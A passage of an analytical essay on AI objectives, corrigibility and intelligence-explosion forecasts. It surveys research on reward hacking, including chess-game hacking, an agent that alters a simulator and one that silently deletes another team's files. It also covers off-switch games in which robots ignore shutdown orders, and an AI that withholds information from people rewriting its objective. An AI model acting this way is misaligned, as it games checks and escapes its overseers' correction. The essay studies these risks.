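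People in this model know exactly how much they value each attribute. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can tell in advance when optimising a real system further will start to do harm, and they want a limit on optimisation itself. Regular checks could still work if the harm becomes visible while it is small. But Maier and colleagues point out that a system can change its surroundings, as when recommendations alter what users do. An objective that was suitable at the last check may then be unsuitable by the next.

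### How much would people have to specify?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, show what the alternative to updating would require. They consider a very capable agent whose objective depends only on outcomes and never changes. To avoid catastrophe, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{\epsilon}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-\epsilon}\right]$$

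Here $v$ is the lowest acceptable average value of the outcome, and $\epsilon$ is roughly the value people would get from an agent optimising an arbitrary objective. An agent that tries to bring about a particular outcome succeeds with probability at most $p$, averaged over the environments it might face. The bound grows as $p$ shrinks because most outcomes people approve in advance turn out to be unattainable, so people have to approve many alternatives.

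The bound can be small. If $v$ is 0.5, $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, it is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the objective might need millions or billions of such descriptions. Their first theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They prove a second version in which similar outcomes share a value, but argue that this sharing is unlikely to reduce the bound enough. That argument seems the weakest step, since people and trained models both judge new cases by their resemblance to old ones.

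Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually patch a failure once they have identified it, but there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. In their example, a coding agent that runs an energy grid has to minimise power cuts and pass simulated safety tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An engineer who notices the new thresholds can correct the objective, but if the first sign of trouble is a catastrophic blackout, the correction comes too late. They leave open when continual updating would prevent catastrophe.

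They also prove that, given a poor objective, an agent with limited capabilities can do better than one with no limits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield pass on similar advice from economists, which is to weaken rewards for a measurable task when it competes with an unmeasurable one. A school might pay its teachers a fixed salary for this reason.

### A second machine that protects $y$

So far no robot has defended $y$. Suppose a second robot maximises $y$, and the two robots split the total of 10 in proportion to their strength. If they are equally strong, the result is (5, 5). If the first is nine times as strong, the result is (9, 1), and utility is still 2.2. Utility drops to about zero only when the first robot is 99 times as strong. These results assume that the robots don't waste the budget fighting each other. The second robot also comes too late if the first has already used up $y$ or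 become far stronger.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a related case in which a person takes advice from several misaligned AIs. For example, a doctor consults AIs from competing drug companies, each of which recommends good treatments but also favours its own company's drugs. These biases average out because each drug has only one manufacturer. More generally, the paper proves that if the user's utility is close to a weighted mix of the AIs' utilities, competition can serve the user about as well as a perfectly aligned AI. One version of the result requires the user to evaluate all the AIs first and then work only with the best.

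In the paper's test of the premise, 100 variants of a prompt judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. A weighted mix of the variants matched the original prompt's judgements substantially better than any single variant did. But the AIs in the theory only advise a person, who still makes the decision. A mix of AIs also gives no weight to $y$ if none of the individual AIs does.

### Terms nobody wrote down

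Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI's objective to a contract. A complete contract would cover every situation, but people rarely manage to write one because they can't foresee everything, and some terms would cost too much to draft or depend on facts that no court could verify. Contracts work anyway because courts and social norms fill the gaps.

Suppose a worker's contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. If a vase is in her path, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot that is rewarded for each box and not penalized for breaking things will ignore the vase.

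A model that contains only the written objective leaves these institutions out. Adding them weakens the argument that the machine will cause harm, provided that penalties affect what it does. In the two-attribute example, a penalty worth more than one unit of $x$ for each unit of $y$ destroyed would remove the robot's reason to convert $y$. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can predict which actions a community would punish and count the punishment against those actions. They don't think a fixed list of norms would be enough. For example, breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, but perhaps not if the patients consider the vase sacred.

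Courts usually act after the damage is done, and their penalties don't deter an AI that can escape them. Norms may also be missing when an AI does something new, because nobody has yet decided whether it is wrong. A more strategic AI could lengthen the delay. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that if it expects people to rewrite its objective, it may withhold information to stop them.

### Reward hacking in current models

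Reward hacking is when an AI raises its measured score by exploiting gaps in the measure. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, and the earlier o1-preview attempted to in 36%.

Some newer models rarely cheat in other tests. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results from the safety firm Gray Swan's tests of 25 scenarios in 11 environments. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap suggests that developers can make reward hacking rare, at least in situations like these. We can't tell from these rates whether revised objectives were the reason, and the chess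 experiment is too different to serve as a baseline.

One of Gray Swan's cases closely matches the two-attribute example. An agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, which stores files that programmers reuse. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. The task specified free space but didn't mention the other team's work, which the agent could delete to gain space. Improving the instruction afterward would protect other files but wouldn't restore the deleted one.

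Developers can also repair the scoring system. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open-source reward models, which score other models' answers during training, and found severe failures in particular categories. It proposes editing the part of the reward model that produces the score, using examples from selected categories of hacking, so someone must first have identified at least some kinds of hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, recommends that researchers report whether the behaviour continues after they close a loophole.

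A model that learns to exploit a loophole in one training task may start to misbehave on others. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran. Training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not prevent the wider misalignment. The researchers also trained models with every known loophole closed, and these models did not learn to hack. The researchers could close them all because they had designed the environment to be hackable and knew where the loopholes were.

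## The off-switch argument: one overseer, one machine, one decision

Checking an AI's objective is useful only if the AI lets people act on what they find. An AI with a fixed goal seems to have a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't pursue the goal afterward. But in *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved that if a machine wants to satisfy a rational person's preferences but is unsure what they are, it never loses by letting that person switch it off. Their proof covers one machine, one person and one decision.

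### Why an unsure machine defers

A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person. She can tell whether the action would be good for her, but she can't write her preferences down completely, so the robot knows only how likely each value of $U$ is. It has three choices:

- It can act without giving her a chance to intervene, which is worth $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting while she either approves it or switches the robot off.

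The robot's only aim is to get her as much utility as possible. A rational person approves the action when $U$ is at least 0, so deferring brings $U$ when that is positive and 0 otherwise. A robot that doesn't ask can only act if $U$ is positive on average and switch itself off if it isn't. Deferring is therefore at least as good:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The left side uses the better option in each case instead of a single option for all cases, as the right side does. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

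In an example that is not in the paper, the action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting has an expected value of 9 − 2 = 7. Deferring has an expected value of 9, because the person blocks the action whenever it would be bad.

The argument requires her decision to depend on $U$. If the switch were triggered at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 3.5. The robot must also have something to learn. In the power-seeking theorems, the agent already knows its reward function, so it learns nothing about what to value from a shutdown order.

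Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is more likely to defer but produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### An overseer who makes mistakes

Suppose the person errs at rate $e$ in both directions, blocking good actions and approving bad ones. Deferring is then worth

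$$9(1-e)-2e=9-11e,$$

which is less than 7 once $e$ is above about 18%. Most of the loss comes from good actions that she blocks. If she never blocked one, the robot would lose nothing by deferring, even if she also approved every bad action. An overseer that permissive would, of course, prevent no harm.

The table extends the example to other cases. All the figures are illustrative.

| Case | Acting | Deferring | Best choice |
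|---|---|---|---|
| She never errs | 7 | 9 | Defer |
| She errs 10% of the time | 7 | 7.9 | Defer |
| She errs 20% of the time | 7 | 6.8 | Act |
| She never errs, but waiting costs 3 | 7 | 6 | Act |
| She errs 10% of the time and waiting costs 1 | 7 | 6.9 | Act |
| The robot is 99% sure the action is good, and she errs 5% of the time | 9.7 | 9.4 | Act |
| The bad outcome is −200, and she errs 20% of the time | −11 | 3.2 | Defer |

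In the last row, acting is worse than switching off, so the robot chooses between deferring and switching itself off. It defers unless the overseer errs more than about 31% of the time. High stakes therefore make this robot more cautious, provided it knows that they are high.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes overrule people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. They model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, and find that the robot defers if its uncertainty is large enough compared with the person's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

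An AI may stop deferring to a human if there is even a small chance that the human's answer will mislead it. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an AI assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. By the assistant's estimate, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is therefore worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is reliable. Her answer could be misleading because the assistant mishears her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. If the chance of this is above about 1.2%, the assistant does better to book without asking.

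Neth argues that this undermines the purpose of the game, which was to spare designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly. If answers can mislead, whether the AI defers depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, and those beliefs are presumably just as hard to get right.

Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. When the person in the first example errs 20% of the time, the action is still worth about 0.8 on average even after she says no. A robot that could hear her answer and then decide for itself would act anyway. More information never makes this robot worse off by its own estimate, but having to obey can. Neth adds that some decision rules, including some that give extra weight to the worst case, can lead an agent to avoid information altogether.

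### When asking has a cost

In the first example, asking gains 2, so it is no longer worthwhile if the delay loses more than 2, perhaps because a rival moves first. For decisions where some options expire, *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) similarly divides the value of waiting into the gain from adapting to new information and the loss from delay. Competition between AI developers could increase that loss. On the other hand, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that deferring in time is more valuable when early mistakes are irreversible.

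The overseer's attention is also limited. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a system in which a language model can pass questions to a queue of human experts. Each question adds to the queue and so raises the expected loss from later ones. The system should ask only when the expected loss from accepting its own answer is greater than the loss from review, including this effect on the queue. It would still defer on its most doubtful answers. But if a thousand robots shared one overseer, the effect on the queue might be enough to stop each of them from asking, even if any one of them would have asked had it been alone.

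Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, allow for human error and costly messages. They find that an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility. This uncertainty is not sufficient, as the table shows.

### More than one decision

*CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the game to many rounds. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which an AI observes and interacts with a person to learn their preferences. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

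In their example, the game lasts 100 rounds, and the robot has one action worth −1 and another worth 1. The robot proposes the first action, and the person tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it would have no reason to refuse, but with 99 rounds left it does better by staying on and proposing the other action.

Freedman and Gleave restore deference by also letting the person answer "wait". She can then reject one action without ending the game, so the robot can infer from an order to shut down that none of its actions is worth taking. This works if she judges correctly, but people find long plans hard to judge. Splitting the plans into small steps would make them easier to judge, but few people would want a household robot that asked permission for each step.

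In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) drop the assumptions that there is only one decision and that asking for feedback is no burden. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The human can intervene only if the AI asks. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, extra autonomy that benefits the AI cannot harm the human. Asking must be a burden, and any change by either player that improves their own result must raise a shared function by the same amount.

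They treat these conditions as specifications for a designer to meet, rather than assuming the conditions hold naturally. In simulated tool-use tasks, two language models trained this way learned to ask and oversee mainly at risky points, which reduced safety violations. Deference persists over many rounds here, but it is selective, and the setting is designed to be cooperative.

### A robot that is unsure about the wrong thing

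*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops the assumption that the robot's model of human preferences is correct. In its example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe one is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so the robot counts the −50 as 54. The faulty robot doesn't know which case it is in, but it expects at least 2 from the risky action either way. Nothing the person says can change its choice, so it ignores an order to shut down.

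The fault and the bad case occur together 5% of the time. This lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5, more than she can gain in the remaining cases. The original theorem doesn't apply because it requires the robot to have correct beliefs about her preferences after hearing from her.

If designers instead hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But the rule applies only after the robot receives an order, and Carey shows that a faulty robot may still have a reason to avoid receiving one.

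*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. The essay discusses an objection that MIRI put to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley: an AI that has learned everything it can about people's preferences may have no uncertainty left, and so no reason to defer. This may be harmless if it has learned them correctly, but an AI that is wrongly convinced you love vanilla ice cream won't change its mind when you ask for chocolate, as a commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post points out.

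Deference can weaken well before that point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person is the only source of information in their game. In the first example, if evidence from another source raises the robot's confidence from 90% to 99%, the gain from asking a perfect overseer falls from 2 to 0.2.

### When each side knows something different

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the person rational and the feedback free but give each side private information. In their main example, an AI has code that will delete some files. The person knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

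| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the person can't tell whether it has legacy or modern code. Her best policy is then to approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So it can be better for the AI to act without asking, even when its overseer is perfectly rational.

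If the AI can tell her which type of code it has, she can approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. Giving the person only some of the missing information can make the AI defer less often. In another version of the game, showing her the full version number instead of just the first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the AI asks her less often.

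In these games, the person benefits when the AI doesn't ask her, because both of them maximise her payoff. Garber and colleagues worry that a payoff function may not capture everything she wants. If it doesn't, an AI that bypasses her to maximise it may do harm.

An assistant that knows more than the person may also have good reason to disobey her. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) studies interactions of several steps in which an assistant can override an instruction in order to prevent harm. Some assistants end up in "safety traps", where they avoid harm indefinitely but never achieve what the person wanted.

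### Several people, or several robots

Suppose an action is worth 10 to Ann and −20 to Ben, and the robot wants to maximise their total. If only Ann controls the switch, she approves the action, and the total is −10. If Ben also has a switch, he can block the action, but he would also block one worth 100 to Ann and −1 to him. The proof requires an overseer whose approval shows whether $U$ is positive, and neither Ann's nor Ben's approval shows that here. The robot could ask how strongly they feel, but that would give both of them a reason to exaggerate.

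Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to such cases, so people may behave strategically and make their preferences harder to learn. In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that people's own work can reveal their preferences honestly if they must earn a large enough share of the rewards themselves before the robot helps. That gives the robot better information but doesn't settle who may switch it off. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists developers, deploying organisations, operators and users as parties with a claim on an agent's behaviour, and treats whose interests come first as partly a governance question.

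*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) adds a second robot. Whether both robots ask for supervision depends on what they believe about the game and about the person's rationality. In one case, where the robots may have conflicting interests, one of them becomes more willing to ask as the person becomes less rational.

### How much uncertainty can do

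Designers could also give deference priority over the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet five standard conditions for corrigibility in every environment of a broad class, and proposes separate objectives with safety ranked above the task. A robot that ranked deference first would ask even an overseer who erred 30% of the time, although asking would bring 5.7 instead of 7 in the first example. Someone would still have to implement the ranking correctly, but Carey thinks relying on one small, verified module is more realistic than relying on a flawless model of human preferences.

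Without such a ranking, uncertainty about human preferences still gives a robot a reason to defer, but other considerations can outweigh it. In the first example, with an error rate of $e$ and a waiting cost of $c$, deferring is better than acting when

$$2(1-e)>9e+c.$$

The left side is the harm that the overseer's correct refusals prevent, and the right side is the value of the good actions she blocks plus the value lost by waiting. The 2 and the 9 come from the robot's beliefs, but $e$ and $c$ depend on the overseer and the surroundings. People can therefore strengthen a robot's reason to defer without changing the robot, by giving overseers more time and better information or by making delay less harmful.

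## The intelligence explosion: a feedback loop with everything else held fixed

How much time overseers have depends on how fast AI improves. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that it could improve very fast. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

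The ability to design a better machine doesn't guarantee an explosion, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) therefore asks how much extra cognitive work a machine gets by reinvesting its work in better algorithms and faster computers. He proposed that people on each side of the debate draw a curve of these returns and check it against history, including human evolution and the growth of computing power. Later researchers did something similar with a model from growth economics. Its simplest version has one developer, a fixed stock of computers and an outside world that does not respond.

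### Does each doubling come sooner?

Suppose that software twice as good lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Let $r$ be the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input, meaning all the research done so far, doubles once. Each doubling of software then takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research, it also works twice as fast after each doubling, so the time a doubling takes changes by a factor of

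$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}.$$

Progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table shows how long ten doublings would take if the first takes four months. Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times better.

| $r$ | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | About 6,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | About 8 years |
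| 1 | 1 | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 25 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 10 months |

The model already allows for the common objection that ideas get harder to find. When $r$ is 1.2, each doubling takes about 1.8 times as much research as the last. Progress still accelerates because the amount of research done per month doubles with each doubling.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a range for $r$ bounded by the values in the table's first and last rows, with a middle value of 1.2. Earlier estimates by the research institute Epoch AI for narrower kinds of software also fall on both sides of 1, somewhat below it for the chess engine Stockfish and above it for computer vision. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude from such evidence that the loop could overcome diminishing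 returns. Their caution seems right, since modest changes in $r$ determine whether it would, and all the estimates come from periods when people did the research.

Davidson and Houlden's full model also includes an initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and a limit to how good software can get. Forethought, which published the paper, estimates about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold improvement might mean a thousand times as many AI researchers, each four times as fast and significantly more capable. The paper's summary describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and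 expresses little confidence in the specific numbers. In a later discussion of the paper, Davidson accepted that the software limit is much more uncertain than the model assumes, which makes a very dramatic explosion more plausible.

### Experiments need computers

So far the model counts only researchers, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Economists describe such a combination with a production function. Let $L$ be research labour, $K$ the computing power available for experiments and $F$ the speed of research, with all three equal to 1 today. If the two inputs have equal weight, then

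$$F=\left(\tfrac12K^{\rho}+\tfrac12L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=1-\frac1\sigma.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to $2KL/(K+L)$. This approaches $2K$ as $L$ grows, so an unlimited supply of AI researchers could at most double the speed of research. Ten times the computing power would raise that limit to 20 times the original speed.

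| $\sigma$ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour | Speed with unlimited labour and 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 | 320 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit | No limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses the case in the third row, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. At that limit, a month would still bring more than two years' worth of progress.

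The last row has no ceiling, but it doesn't guarantee an explosion. When $\sigma$ is 1 and computing power is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the speed of research by only $\sqrt2$, about 1.4. With $r$ at 1.2, each doubling of software then takes 1.26 times as long as the last, so progress slows down. It would speed up only if $r$ were above 2.

But better software may also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If the same computers can run twice as many useful experiments after each doubling, then $K$ effectively doubles along with $L$, and $r$ again needs only to be above 1. This depends largely on whether small experiments can predict what will work in the largest models.

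Whitfill and Wu (2025) faced this question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, where they estimated the elasticity in two ways, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they measured research compute directly, the estimate was about 2.6, which means that labour can easily replace compute. When they instead measured how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the leading models, the estimate was close to zero, which means that labour can hardly replace compute.

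The two estimates differ because the leading models grew so much over the decade. Computing power became cheaper, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, as one would expect if computing power and researchers were good substitutes. But a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive, and companies did not respond by replacing experiments with researchers. Neither measure is obviously right, because researchers learn a good deal from small models but some methods work only at large scale. Data from four companies over ten years is also weak evidence of what would happen with millions of AI researchers.

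Equal weights are at least a reasonable starting point. Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent \$700 million on salaries and \$1 billion on research compute in 2024. But the elasticity might change, and Whitfill suggests that if it fell below 1 during an explosion, progress could take off for a while and then fizzle out.

Other bottlenecks concern time and organisation. Eth and Davidson point out that training a model from scratch takes months, although they think developers could find ways around this. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that researchers also need ways to divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. These methods have usually improved fast enough, but might not if the number of researchers suddenly grew a thousandfold. Anthropic's teams of AI agents are an early attempt to improve such methods.

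### Rivals, chips and money

Holding computing power fixed leaves out growth that is already happening, which makes an explosion look less likely if experiments are the bottleneck. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing power used in notable training runs had grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010. If computing power for experiments grew at the same rate, the ceiling in the first row of the table would rise from 2 to 9 within a year. Research would then advance at a pace set by the supply of chips, instead of jumping once and stopping.

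Compute can grow only if chip factories, power stations and lenders keep up, and they may not. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expected growth in both training compute and the number of human researchers to slow. But the prospect of much faster research would give investors a reason to pay for more chips. Relaxing the assumption of fixed compute therefore raises the ceiling by an amount that depends on industries outside AI research.

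AI could speed up those industries too. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes a loop in which AI designs better chips and a wider one in which it also helps build the factories. Both might start more gradually than a software explosion, but they could happen even if the software loop stalled. A software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, whereas the widest loop would need many industries and countries to take part.

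Rivals also learn from a leader's discoveries. The evaluation nonprofit METR studied research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI able to replace human researchers, and perhaps the model itself.

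Copying by rivals limits the leader's lead but does not slow the leader's own feedback loop. Suppose a rival is always six months behind. If software doubles in quality every four months, the leader's software is 2.8 times as good as the rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's is 64 times as good. In an explosion, copying therefore keeps rivals from falling further behind only if they copy faster as progress speeds up. Even a large lead might not give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

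### Longer tasks

The most widely cited evidence about the pace of progress is METR's time horizon. To calculate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. At the reported rate, horizons would reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, in a little under two years.

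The trend does not measure $r$, because a steady doubling time could come from AI improving itself with $r$ equal to 1 or from human researchers with growing budgets and no help from AI. A drop in the doubling time would be better evidence of a feedback loop, though a new training method could also cause that drop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that several measures of capability began to rise faster around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. It cautions that the gains may be smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

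ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, including people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time therefore doesn't mean that AI is advancing by equal steps in difficulty.

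Research also involves judgement, such as choosing which question to study. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Work inside companies seems harder than the test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at an 80% success rate. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. These results weaken forecasts that treat a month-long test horizon as the ability to do a month of research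 unaided, but they don't show that AI contributes little, since AI can speed up research by doing many short tasks.

A different measure points to a recent acceleration. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Lower log-perplexity means that a model predicts text better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This measure avoids the problem of choosing tasks and timing people, but it covers only one developer and one kind of text. We also can't tell from the trend alone how much of the change came from AI doing research.

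### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that the company's Claude model had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings used for these estimates, so the estimates depend on how well an AI can judge who led a piece of work.

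Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows that AI's effect on research depends not only on the share of tasks it does but also on how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Suppose all tasks take equally long and each must be finished before the next starts. If AI did 26% of them instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would go only $1/0.74$, or about 1.35, times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, so automating the last tasks could speed up research much more than automating the first.

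METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. That is more than the calculation above allows, so if METR is right, AI must also have sped up much of the work that people led.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method used to interpret the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump in capability followed by growth at the old rate. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. METR is confident that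 faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of its reasoning.

Doubling the overall rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. By Forethought's 2025 figures, growth in computing power supplied about 40% of progress and better software about 60%. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve 2.7 times as fast to double the overall rate. When $\sigma$ is 1 and experiments have half the weight, that requires about seven times the research labour ($2.7^2$).

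Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same reasoning and gets four to nine times. She raises her guess to about ten because faster progress has already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement lower, at about five, and disputes an earlier statement by Anthropic that implied about forty. If the requirement is five rather than forty, each further gain in labour produces more progress.

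### Forecasts for 2027

METR's estimate led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to shorten its timelines sharply in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI by itself had sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%. They all now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, an AI that a company would prefer to the best human research team will arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

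They reached the 2027 date by several methods. Extrapolating AI's judgement about research directions in a straight line gave July or September 2027, while extending staff members' own estimates of their speed-up gave mid-2028. They also took their existing model of AI progress and kept only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. Half of those reached the milestone by February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the histories to match a lower speed-up in May.

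Several of these results rely on figures from Anthropic, so they are less independent than their number suggests. The observed speed-up was also very unlikely under the model before filtering, so the histories that remain have unusual settings. Those settings may be correct, but the forecasters had not settled why the model was wrong.

Their record is mixed. In *AI 2027*, the scenario they published in 2025, AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February 2026 that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. But on METR's figures, the speed-up from AI is now five months ahead of the scenario. The group had also stopped relying mainly on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need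 to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

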